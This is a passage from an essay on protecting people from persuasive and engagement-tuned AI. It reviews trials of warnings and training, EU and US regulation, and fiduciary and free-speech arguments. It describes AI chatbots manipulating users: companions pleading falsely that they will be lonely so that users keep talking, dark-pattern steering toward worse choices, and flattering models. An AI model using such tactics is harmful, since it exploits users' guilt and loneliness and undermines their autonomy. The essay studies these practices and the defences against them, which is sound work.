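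The 48.1% looks odd beside another of Orchinik and Rand's results. Their pooled estimate of the reduction was only 2.06 points, which is about a quarter of the control group's average shift of 8.42 points rather than nearly half.

The figures are consistent because the control group's shift varied a lot between topics and studies, and the two calculations average over this variation differently. To get the percentage, the researchers divided the reduction on each topic by the control group's shift on that topic, then pooled the results. If the control group shifts by 4 points on housing and 12 on family values, and the warning halves both, the reductions are 2 and 6 points, but the pooled percentage is 50% whatever weight each topic gets.

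The pooled reduction in points depends on how the topics are weighted, and a meta-analysis gives more weight to more precise estimates. If housing gets nine tenths of the weight because many more people discussed it, the pooled reduction is 2.4 points. If the average control shift weights the two topics equally, it is 8 points. Dividing 2.4 by 8 gives a 30% reduction, even though the warning halved the shift on each topic.

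The percentage is therefore the better guide to how well the warning worked, though measured in points, the warning changed people's final opinions only slightly. The true percentage may be higher, because some of the control group's shift would probably have happened without any persuasion. People who give a very high or low rating tend to give a more moderate one the next time, and because the chatbot nearly always argued against a person's starting position, this drift would have looked like persuasion. A warning could not have prevented it.

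### Learning how a model is trained

Warning people that persuasion may be coming doesn't teach them much about how it works. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which learners play a language model in training. They predict the next word in a text, imitate example answers, and choose between pairs of replies while a reward score rises or falls. Along the way they produce persuasive messages about losing weight and see how a model can use emotion and personal details. The control group watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI.

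Each of the 274 participants then talked to one of three AI agents. One asked for a donation to Save the Children. Another tried to get money by any means, for no specific cause. The third helped people book a hotel in New York and promoted certain hotels as "Featured". The money was imaginary, but the researchers asked participants to treat it as real.

| AI agent | Persuaded after the history video | Persuaded after the tutorial |
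|---|---|---|
| Charity | 75.9% | 69.2% |
| Money with no cause | 32.4% | 26.2% |
| Hotel booking | 60.0% | 44.7% |
| All three | 59.4% | 48.2% |

After adjusting for differences such as previous experience with AI, Fan and colleagues estimated that the tutorial reduced the odds of persuasion by 42% (an odds ratio of 0.58). The odds are the chance that someone is persuaded divided by the chance that they aren't. The number of people persuaded falls by less than 42%. For example, if an agent persuades 50 of 100 untrained people, the odds are 1. The tutorial would lower the odds to 0.58, which is a chance of about 37% (0.58 / 1.58), so the agent would persuade about 13 fewer people in every 100.

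The estimate is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.35 to 0.96, so the 37% could be as low as 26% or as high as 49%. At 49%, the tutorial would hardly be worth the time. The effect was not statistically significant for any of the three agents individually.

The trial also gives a reason to distrust questionnaires about AI literacy. The tutorial made people more confident that they could explain how AI is trained, but it did not clearly raise their confidence that they notice when AI influences them or can prevent it. People's overall rating of their own AI literacy also did not predict whether the agent persuaded them. If the tutorial protected people, it did so through something the questionnaire did not measure. A school that used such a questionnaire to choose between courses could easily choose the wrong one.

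A third trial had a less certain result. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot scripted to use dark patterns, designs that trick or pressure users into choices they would not otherwise make. For instance, the chatbot flattered people and favoured a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. Two groups of 30 read a briefing about these tactics beforehand, and one group also wrote an example. Both groups went along with the chatbot's steering about 60% of the time, compared with 72% in an untrained group. That gap is about as large as the one in Fan and colleagues' trial, but in groups this small it was not statistically significant.

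### What older research found

*Forewarned and Forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) used two meta-analyses to combine experiments on warning people about attempts to persuade them, a subject psychologists studied long before there were persuasive chatbots. Warned people tended to resist an appeal once it arrived and defend their existing views. But when the subject didn't matter much to them, a warning could move them towards the persuader's position before they heard any argument. One possible reason is that people dislike thinking of themselves as easily led, and someone who already agrees can't be persuaded. Warnings may therefore work better for political opinions than for small choices people barely care about, such as which hotel to book.

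Inoculation adds practice with weakened examples. The 2026 essay *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* proposes it as a model for AI literacy, citing a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains in which inoculated people also resisted arguments their training had not covered. Education needs that kind of transfer to protect people against new tactics. However, most recent experiments test whether people can judge headlines and social media posts, which can't adapt to a reader's objections as a chatbot can.

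The results for headlines and posts are mixed. The meta-analysis *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* covers 42 studies. On average, inoculation made false information seem less credible, by 0.36 standard deviations, and true information more credible, by 0.20, but did not significantly reduce people's willingness to share false information. These averages deserve caution because Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025) report serious problems with the methods behind them in *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*.

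*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* reports less encouraging results from a large experiment. An inoculation about accuracy helped people with only one of four kinds of statement, false claims in favour of delaying climate action, and even there the improvement was about a tenth of a standard deviation.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

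Training can make people reject more falsehoods without improving their judgement. Suppose a pupil reads ten true messages and ten false ones. Before a lesson, she rejects six of the false messages and two of the true ones. Afterwards, she rejects eight false messages and four true ones, but only because she has become more suspicious of all messages. Her discernment would have improved if she had rejected eight false messages and still only two true ones.

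Researchers disagree about whether inoculation games help people tell true from false or only make them more sceptical in general. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* describes two critical studies that found a general rise in scepticism and no improvement in telling true from false. In reply, *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 33 experiments with about 37,000 participants and found that both games and videos improved this ability. An independent team should repeat the analysis, because one of the researchers, Sander van der Linden, helped to develop the game *Bad News*. For now, though, the amount of data behind it makes some real improvement more likely than not.

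How a lesson treats honest persuasion may matter. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, taught American adults about 13 groups of persuasion strategies, such as appeals to fear and borrowed authority. They reminded some participants that using such a strategy doesn't make a claim false. The 749 participants, including comparison groups, then rated true claims and false ones that an AI had written.

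On average, the full lesson did not significantly widen the gap between people's ratings of true and false claims. For claims on unfamiliar topics, it widened the gap by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale, though the confidence interval ran from almost zero to 0.80. Belief in true claims did not change. People learning about AI persuasion may likewise gain most on subjects they know little about, where they also need the most help.

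The trials with persuasive chatbots provide less evidence about discernment. Orchinik and Rand chose political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, so they had no right answer to measure people's judgement against. They found that the warning had no significant effect on general trust in generative AI, but someone whose general trust is unchanged could still dismiss a good argument from a particular chatbot.

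A smaller shift can be a sign of good judgement, because a one-sided case deserves less weight even if every claim in it is true. All the participants who read Orchinik and Rand's warning then faced a persuader. But most people who read such a warning in everyday life would then talk to a chatbot with no instructions to change their minds, and they might learn less from it than they should.

Fan and colleagues found a possible drawback of this kind, since the charity agent also persuaded fewer people after the tutorial. They accept that the tutorial may build a general resistance that doesn't distinguish good causes from bad ones. The amounts people promised are more encouraging. With those who promised nothing counted as zero, trained people promised the charity an average of about $50 and untrained people about $47. Trained people promised the agent with no cause about $11, and untrained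 people about $20. One would expect this pattern if the tutorial had taught people to tell the two agents apart, but the money was imaginary, and only 11 people in each group promised the second agent anything.

Researchers could settle the question by adapting the experiments in which GPT-4o argued for or against conspiracy theories. They would give half the participants a lesson first and add a third chatbot that summarised the evidence fairly. Suppose untrained people moved 12 points in whichever direction the chatbot argued. If trained people moved 11 points towards the truth but only 4 towards the falsehood, and learned as much from the fair summary as untrained people did, the lesson would have taught discernment. If they moved 6 points in either direction, the lesson would have made them as resistant to true claims as to false ones.

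### How long the protection lasts

Orchinik and Rand's participants read the warning just before the conversation, and Fan and colleagues' participants went from the tutorial to the persuasion in one sitting. Outside a study, months may pass between taking a course and meeting a persuasive chatbot, and neither study tested the effect of teaching after such a delay.

The best evidence comes from studies of inoculation against misinformation. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people, some of whom were tested again after about 10 or 30 days. A written lesson about the scientific consensus on climate change had an effect of 0.74 standard deviations immediately, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29. The effect of the game *Bad News* fell from 0.78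 to 0.24 in nine days and was no longer statistically significant. A short video about manipulative emotional language had a weaker initial effect, about 0.30, but it was still 0.23 after 29 days.

The written lesson lost more than half its effect in a month. Follow-ups to the persuasion experiments showed that opinions changed by an AI fade at a similar rate. But a persuader still has an advantage, because they can choose to act the day before an election, when the effect of an earlier lesson may have faded.

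Maertens and colleagues also tested short refreshers, called boosters, about ten days after the first lesson. For the video, the booster's content seemed to make a big difference.

| Refresher after the first video | Effect after 29 days (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.23 |
| A reminder that misinformation is a threat | 0.26 |
| The same video again | 0.25 |
| A new explanation of how to spot the tactic | 0.44 |

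Across the experiments, how much people remembered of the training predicted their resistance better than how motivated they felt. Schools should therefore review the content with students, not just repeat that AI is dangerous. Repeat training did not always work, though. People who played a second version of *Bad News* remembered more of what it taught, but a month after the first game they were not significantly better than untrained people at recognising misinformation.

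Tests may work as refreshers too. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* describes an earlier experiment in which the benefits of a 15-minute game had worn off after two months, but lasted for three months among people who were tested repeatedly in between. This suits schools, which test pupils anyway, but it complicates research, because measuring how long a lesson's effects last can prolong them.

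Longer courses may do better than single sessions. In the Indian state of Bihar, Priyadarshi Amar, Sumitra Badrinathan and colleagues ran a field experiment with about 13,500 pupils in 583 villages. Pupils who were offered a four-month course on health misinformation became better at telling true information from false. The improvement lasted at least four months after the course ended and extended to political claims the course had not covered. Their parents improved too. This is the strongest reason to think that schools can teach lasting discernment, but the experiment tested how pupils judged claims, not how they would respond to a chatbot built to persuade them. The trials of AI persuasion described here recruited only adults.

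It would be difficult to test whether a course's protection persists in everyday use. Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks of secret persuasion shifted opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations. A course that halved this effect would prevent a shift of 0.017, and a simple comparison would need more than 50,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Open persuasion has a much larger effect, so testing a course against it would be more practical.

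Researchers could recruit people who use an assistant for their own purposes, give some of them a course, and give half of those a refresher. The assistant would later argue for one side of an issue without a fresh warning, after one week for some people and after two months or six for others. Each person would face only one test, because an earlier test could remind them of the course. The course's effect would have lasted if trained people tested at six months still shifted their views clearly less than untrained people did.

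### Guilt and habit

Warnings and tutorials help someone who has mistaken a persuader for a neutral source. They may do much less for Carol, who recognises the plea as an attempt to persuade her and still feels guilty.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people often noticed a manipulative tactic but did not resist it. Participants could flag any message that seemed manipulative. The tactic they flagged most often was the chatbot falsely claiming to have human feelings or memories, yet they still followed 73% of the suggestions that came with it. People who scored better on a test of spotting misinformation flagged more messages but were no less likely to do what the chatbot suggested.

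Learning about an influence afterwards may not change much either. In an experiment reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose a book and later learned which books had been sponsored. They could then keep their choice or take a cash bonus. In one condition the share who kept the book fell by 3.2 percentage points, and in another by 1.2, which was not significant. Some people may have kept their book because they wanted to read it, so this doesn't show that they were unable to resist the influence.

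Research on trigger warnings, which alert people to distressing material, raises a related doubt. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* concludes that the warnings did not change people's emotional response to the material and reliably increased their distress beforehand. Similarly, Carol may find a sad goodbye just as painful even if she knows it is coming.

The comparison is inexact because a trigger warning leaves the material as upsetting as before, while a lesson about engagement tuning could remove the reason for Carol's guilt. If she feels guilty because she believes she is hurting someone, the feeling may weaken if the lesson convinces her otherwise. But the lesson may not help if her guilt comes from a reflex to answer anyone who sounds sad.

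The persuasion trials provide only limited evidence. In Orchinik and Rand's housing experiment, GPT-4.1 used emotional appeals in half of the conditions, and the researchers found no significant variation across conditions in how well the warning worked. But participants had no relationship with that chatbot and lost nothing by disagreeing with it. The agent with no cause in Fan and colleagues' trial came closer to applying pressure, since it tried to build a relationship with people and made its request seem urgent. It persuaded slightly fewer trained people than untrained people, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

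Habits are even harder to change through teaching. If Carol opens the app at eleven every night without thinking, she isn't responding to a message she could learn to question. None of these trials followed people's everyday use of a chatbot, so they can't show whether teaching changes it.

A version of the bedtime experiment could compare three lessons for people who talk to an AI companion at night. One group would learn how tuning determines the way a companion says goodbye. Another would practise a plan for leaving until it felt easy. A third would learn about something unrelated, such as how AI generates pictures. For the next three months, the app would record when each person stopped talking each night.

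If people in the first group could explain the tuning but stayed up as late as the third, knowledge alone would not be enough. If the second group stopped closer to their chosen bedtimes, people could learn to refuse by practising. The researchers should also report results separately for the loneliest users and those who had already tried to cut down, because an average improvement could come entirely from people who never found it hard to leave.

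## The case for regulating how AI systems are designed

Teaching Carol about engagement tuning may not help much if she already recognises the companion's plea and feels guilty anyway. A rule against sending the plea would protect her without requiring her to notice, remember or resist anything. Supporters of design regulation therefore want to place the main duty on the companies that operate AI systems.

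Supporters of regulating design argue that the operator controls the design, knows its effects and profits from them. If a chatbot says a sad goodbye that keeps people talking, a user can change only her own response, while the company can change the goodbye for everyone by the next morning. The company can also compare two versions on thousands of people, which tells it more about their effects than a user can learn from her own conversations. Because it benefits from the extra minutes people spend talking, it has little reason to give them up unless the law makes them costly.

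Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, add that manipulative and addictive designs follow predictably from business models that depend on engagement, so removing one bad feature at a time will not solve the problem. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects to laws that leave people to protect themselves against practices that companies "deliberately design, test and profit from". Governments already apply this reasoning to restaurants, where they inspect kitchens rather than expect diners to check that the food is safe.

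The claim about knowledge is the weakest part of the argument. OpenAI got good results from user trials before it released the update that made ChatGPT too flattering, so a company can miss an effect it is well placed to find. But only OpenAI could have run those trials on the unreleased model, and a legal duty would give it a reason to run better ones.

### The bans in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains the most direct prohibition of manipulation by AI, in two parts of Article 5 that have applied since February 2025. Companies that break them risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

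Article 5(1)(a) covers an AI system only if all of these conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, which people cannot consciously perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour. It must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
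- This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The companion's plea to stay is arguably deceptive, because it tells Carol that something will be lonely when probably nothing will. It is not subliminal, because she reads it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the prohibition applies even if nobody intended to manipulate, so the word "purposefully" would not excuse a message that emerged from tuning. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) likewise apply the prohibition to systems that pick up manipulative techniques during training.

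The second condition is harder to meet. Carol meant to go to bed and stayed, so the plea plausibly led her to a decision she would not otherwise have made. But a regulator would also have to show that the plea appreciably impaired her ability to decide. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, a similar plea delayed people only briefly on average.

A single evening probably fails the third condition, because forty minutes of lost sleep is not significant harm. Under the guidelines, psychological harm counts as well as physical and financial harm, and regulators can consider how effects build up over time. A year of such evenings might qualify if Carol lost her job or became seriously depressed, provided a regulator could attribute the harm to the app's messages rather than to whatever had made her lonely.

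Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, even if they use no manipulative technique. Again, the exploitation must materially distort behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. An app that pleaded with a ten-year-old would easily meet the vulnerability condition, and the guidelines warn that systems which imitate human emotion can foster unhealthy attachment in children. Carol's position is weaker. Her loneliness makes her easier to influence, but it does not clearly put her in a protected group, because the Act's examples of a social or economic situation are extreme poverty and belonging to an ethnic or religious minority.

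The bans therefore cover the worst cases but not most engagement tuning. The guidelines do little to change this. They distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which they describe as open and respectful of people's autonomy. They are also not binding, as DLA Piper (2025) pointed out when the Commission published the draft, so courts could interpret the conditions more broadly or more narrowly.

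Since August 2026, the Act has also required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious, but Carol already knows she is talking to one.

The Act's rule on AI literacy became weaker in 2026. Article 4 originally required companies to do their best to ensure their staff knew enough about AI. In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on governments to encourage literacy. The final amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. KI-Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that companies must still take measures to support their employees' AI literacy, but no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a particular level. The duty still doesn't extend to customers.

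The same law added two prohibitions to Article 5, which have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). They cover AI-generated child sexual abuse material and sexual images of people who did not consent, so they do not affect the plea.

### Dark patterns and addictive design

Other European laws regulate interfaces without requiring proof of significant harm. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the Act, partly because its blue tick misled users about whether X had verified an account. The Commission has also been investigating Meta and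 TikTok over addictive design, as Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act* notes.

This ban has two large gaps. It applies to online platforms, which the Act defines as services that store users' information and spread it to the public, so it probably does not cover a private conversation with an AI companion. Article 25 also does not apply to practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers.

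The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would close both gaps, but in December 2026 it was still a proposal. The Commission had published it on 11 November, and Parliament and the national governments had yet to take positions. The Act would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a 2005 consumer law that predates apps designed to hold attention. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would extend a ban much like the one on platforms to every business with an online interface. The Act would apply 12 months after entering into force.

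Consumer law protects people's "transactional decisions". In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out that the proposal would make it explicit that these include continuing to use a service. This clarification matters a great deal for AI companions, because consumer law would then cover a message that kept Carol in a free app, even if she never spent any money.

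The proposal also contains a blacklist of ten dark patterns that would always be unlawful. A leaked draft described by Punto Informatico included making it harder to cancel than to sign up, presenting refusal as a bad choice, and constantly pressing people to change a decision they have made. An app that pleaded with Carol five times in one night would fit the last of these. A single plea would fit less well, although the general ban in Article 10 might still cover it. The Commission could add patterns to the list without a new law, which would help it keep up as tuning finds new tactics.

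The proposal is more cautious about addictive design. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that the term had never appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text before the autumn of 2026. Article 17 recognises that autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks and certain AI interactions can encourage compulsive use, but it mostly just requires companies to provide an off switch. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission considered having such features off by default but rejected this, partly to avoid disrupting business models and consumers' experience. She compares the likely result to cookie banners, which left users to click through confusing choices and then gave industry an argument against privacy law. EDRi, the digital rights network she works for, had proposed in *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) that regulators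 presume addictive design to be unfair if it removes cues to stop or uses emotional profiling, and that features which encourage people to spend more time or money start switched off.

Large fines do not guarantee that companies will comply. The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover under the proposal. If a tactic raises turnover by 2% a year at no extra cost, and a company using it has a one in five chance of the maximum fine, the expected fine is 1.2% of turnover and the tactic is still profitable. It becomes unprofitable only when the chance of a fine exceeds one in three. Regulators therefore need enough staff and evidence to catch companies often, and a higher maximum fine can only partly make up for a lack of them.

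### Laws on AI companions

Several governments have written rules for AI companions. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026. China's rules on human-like AI services were in force by 19 July 2026, when *China Is Cracking Down on AI Companions* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that they aimed to curb "emotional dependence" on chatbots. The entries for China below come from the draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025, and details may have changed in the final version.

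| | Disclosure | Breaks | Minors | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Tell users it is not human at the start and every three hours | No separate rule | No separate rule | No direct rule |
| California | Tell users it is AI if a reasonable person could be misled | Remind known minors every three hours | Break reminders, and measures against sexually explicit content | No direct rule |
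| China (draft) | Tell users prominently that it is AI, and again if they seem dependent | Remind everyone after two hours of continuous use | A special mode, and a guardian's consent for emotional companionship | Do not aim to induce dependence; watch for it and intervene |

The American laws deal mainly with suicide and with deception about whether the user is talking to a human. Both require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services. Neither prohibits a companion from acting sad when a user says goodbye. An early version of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companions from encouraging more engagement or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill.

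Carol wouldn't have seen a timed reminder either, because her whole conversation, including the extra forty minutes, was shorter than the two hours in China's draft or the three in New York and California. The Chinese draft would have helped her in another way, because it prohibited companion services from obstructing users who try to leave and required them to stop promptly when asked. None of the other provisions is aimed at the moment when Carol says goodnight. Whether a plea counts as obstruction would depend on how officials interpreted the rule.

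The EU's proposed KIDS Act, which the Commission published in September 2026, goes further than the American laws but protects only minors. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, writes that Article 14 would cover both companions and general chatbots if minors can access them. Providers would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", assess risks before release, and by default not carry over what a minor said in earlier conversations unless safety requires it. Roeingh also notes that Article 14 does not expressly mention how companies train their models. A company might therefore remove a needy character from its chatbot's instructions but keep training the model to increase the time users spend with it, which could make the chatbot needy again.

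Enforcement against companion apps has so far relied mostly on older laws. Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika €5 million. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that companion platforms have also settled wrongful-death lawsuits, and that SB 243 lets people sue without waiting for a regulator. Someone injured by a violation can claim the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. In New York, only the attorney general can enforce the companion law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

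The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices in almost any industry. Advocacy groups have filed a complaint asking it to act against Replika. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the developer of Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The orders were part of a study, which could lead to enforcement later.

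The FTC's powers apply more readily to false pleas than to tuning in general. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, and a false claim of loneliness might qualify. A practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. A company would answer that Carol could have avoided any injury by closing the app, which would again make her responsible for protecting herself. This answer does not always work. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the FTC's claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made cancelling difficult, although they could have cancelled eventually.

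### Loyalty, scores and tests

Some scholars would base regulation on the relationship between the company and the user instead of a list of forbidden tactics. Doctors and lawyers are fiduciaries, which means they must put the interests of the people who rely on them ahead of their own. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has argued since the mid-2010s that some digital companies should owe similar duties, because users depend on them, give them sensitive information and cannot monitor what the companies do with it. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have developed this idea into a duty of loyalty, which would forbid companies from designing products in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them.

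A duty of loyalty suits AI companions better than most technologies. Carol confides in hers every night, as she might in a therapist. A therapist who kept her talking past midnight to increase the bill would be breaking a duty, even if everything the therapist said was true and Carol enjoyed the session. Likewise, a company with this duty could not design the companion's goodbyes to keep her talking when it knew she wanted to sleep, and nobody would have to decide whether the goodbyes were manipulative.

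Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that company directors already owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders. If a business makes its money by holding people's attention, it can't fully serve users and shareholders at once, so they would rather change the business model than ask the company to act against its own incentives. Defenders of a duty of loyalty to users can answer that the law often limits how directors make money, and that a strict enough duty would itself make the business model unprofitable. The objection is still persuasive against a weak duty, which would let a company advertise its loyalty while changing little.

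Lawmakers could instead ban companies from tuning AI systems to increase the time users spend on them. Inspectors could check this more easily than loyalty, because a company has to record the score it uses in training. But companies could switch to a closely related score, such as the number of messages or the share of users who return the next day. Tuning on users' ratings would also comply with the ban, and could still produce flattery. A better rule might require companies to lower the score for time that users later regret spending.

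Pre-release tests would check the results while leaving companies free to choose their methods. The EU already has a limited version. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess systemic risks, and a voluntary 2025 code of practice lists harmful manipulation among them. However, the code focuses on influence over large populations or people making high-stakes decisions, so an AI companion's goodbyes could easily fall outside it.

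A test for companion apps could copy De Freitas and colleagues' audit and send 200 farewells to each app. If none of the 200 replies contained a plea, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an app that receives ten million farewells a night would respond with 150,000 pleas.

The test would also need to include the users a system is likely to harm. If it harmed only 2% of users, as in Williams and colleagues' simulation, a tester who drew simulated users at random would need 149 for a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Deliberately including vulnerable users would take fewer simulated users, and having an outside body choose them would prevent the developer from tuning its system to pass.

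Sunstein's proposed right not to be manipulated would be the broadest of these measures if legislators wrote it directly into law, but he would rather start by banning the worst practices. The Digital Fairness Act's blacklist comes close to this approach, and it could grow as regulators learn which tactics do the most harm.

### Vagueness and proof

Critics of regulation object that nobody can define manipulation or dependence precisely, so companies can't tell what the law requires, and cautious ones may remove harmless warmth from their products. Roeingh raises this problem about the KIDS Act. A child may confide in an AI companion and find comfort without obvious harm, and the same design may affect a ten-year-old differently from a seventeen-year-old. The grey area begins when the companion acts upset with the child for leaving or presents itself as irreplaceable.

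The rule on memory shows that even precise rules can be hard to draft. A companion that remembers yesterday's argument can feel more like a friend, so limiting memory may reduce attachment. But if a child mentioned suicidal thoughts yesterday, a companion that has forgotten them may miss a warning sign today. The exception for safety covers this case, but it requires the provider to decide which of the things a child says matter for safety.

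Supporters reply that the law already uses vague words, such as "reasonable" and "negligent", which courts and regulators clarify case by case. Lawmakers can also combine a general ban with a list of specific practices, as the Digital Fairness Act does. The list gives companies clear boundaries, and the general ban covers new practices that fall just outside them. This is a good answer for tactics like the sad goodbye, which lawmakers can describe in a sentence. It is less convincing for dependence, which may develop over months of messages that are each harmless alone.

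Harm is also difficult to prove. The AI Act requires significant harm to be at least likely, and no study has yet shown that months of engagement tuning make people less able to stop using a system. A regulator who had to prove this before acting might wait years while the systems changed. Recommendations by Albert and colleagues, summarised in the DSA Observatory's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), include reversing the burden of proof, so that traders must show that their designs do not exploit consumers' vulnerability or their lack of information and power. This makes sense because companies hold the records of their own experiments. But proving that a design exploits nobody may be impossible, so a workable rule would have to specify which tests are enough.

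How much evidence a rule needs could also depend on what users would lose under it. Modest evidence should be enough to ban false pleas, since that would take almost nothing valuable from anybody. A ban on all AI companions would need much stronger evidence, because many people value them.

Some opponents say new laws are unnecessary because existing consumer law already prohibits deceptive design. Domínguez de Olazábal agrees that it often does, but says the practices spread anyway because regulators had to prove unfairness through a complex assessment in each case. The evidence so far supports her view, since dark patterns are common even though the directive has been in place for two decades.

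### Free speech

A chatbot influences people with words, so a rule about its replies may be a rule about speech. This matters most in the United States, where the First Amendment protects many false statements. The Supreme Court said in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) that the state may not burden truthful speech merely because it fears the speech will persuade people to make bad decisions. That ruling would be a serious obstacle to a law against giving voters 37 accurate claims on one side of an issue.

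Regulators have more legal room to restrict engagement tuning. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts as expression when the platform applies its own content standards. The majority left open whether this also covers algorithms that respond only to how users behave. A companion chatbot that sends sad goodbyes because they keep people talking resembles such an algorithm, since possibly no one at the company meant to express loneliness. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida went further in a lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's death, declining at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech at all. The case later settled, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

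Denying free-speech protection to all chatbot output would be dangerous, because a government could then forbid chatbots to criticise it. Users also have an interest in receiving information, whatever produced it. Balkin's idea of fiduciary duties would allow narrower regulation. A state can punish a lawyer for misleading a client without censoring the lawyer's political opinions, because the duty comes from the lawyer's relationship with the client. Rules about the score a system is trained to maximise, or about obstructing users who try to leave, are also easier to defend than rules about which sentences a companion chatbot may use.

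Political persuasion is the hardest kind to regulate, because a government that judged which of a chatbot's claims were acceptable would threaten voters' independence. Lawmakers could more safely require operators to disclose when they have told a chatbot to argue for one side. The chatbot could still make its argument, and people would know to treat it as one-sided.

### Paternalism

Skwire's complaint about experts who dismiss other people's choices applies to legislators too. *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (2026), from the Chinese magazine Beijing Review, describes Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher who has talked to her smart speaker every day for two years. She asks it about the weather and what to wear, and thanks it. An official could see dependence in what she might consider a pleasant habit. A therapist interviewed in TechRadar's *‘No wonder people are turning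 to it’* thinks banning AI companions could make loneliness worse.

A state that overrides such choices can reduce the autonomy it claims to protect, and may have other purposes. Harrison Dupré's full title attributes the Chinese crackdown to the country's shortage of babies. A government that restricts AI companions to get people to marry and have children is steering their lives towards its own goals, as critics accuse companies of doing. Sunstein accepts this point and holds that the moral rule against manipulation applies to officials as well as businesses.

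Rules about dependence can also require intrusive monitoring. China's draft included a requirement for providers to assess users' emotions and level of dependence, so that providers could intervene. A company that did this would learn which users were loneliest and when, and could use that information to keep them talking. Any duty to detect dependence therefore needs a strict limit on what else the company may do with the results.

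Defenders of design regulation can avoid much of the objection by regulating what companies do and leaving users' choices alone. Under a ban on false pleas, Carol could still talk until dawn if she liked, but the machine could not keep her there by pretending to be lonely. Feinberg distinguished hard paternalism, which overrides a person's voluntary choice for her own good, from soft paternalism, which only prevents choices that are not really voluntary. A ban on deception is soft paternalism at most, whereas a compulsory two-hour limit for adults would be hard paternalism.

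This reply doesn't help users who know that the plea is false and enjoy it. If a rule required such features to be off by default, these users could still turn them on. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that 58% of the public consultation respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in. People who answer consultations are not typical consumers, and those who already wanted action were likely to favour a strict default. But the default takes no option away from anyone. Carol could still ask her companion to be sad when she leaves, though the company couldn't turn this on unless she asked.

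## The case for giving users control, and how well the tools work

If Carol can decide whether her AI companion acts sad when she leaves, she could also decide how long it may keep her talking, what it remembers about her, and whether she gets a warning when it tries to change her mind. Supporters of user control think such choices protect autonomy better than laws or lessons do. They see autonomy as self-government, and argue that a regulator who bans a message and a teacher who advises pupils to resist it are both judging how other people should be influenced, whereas user controls let people judge for themselves.

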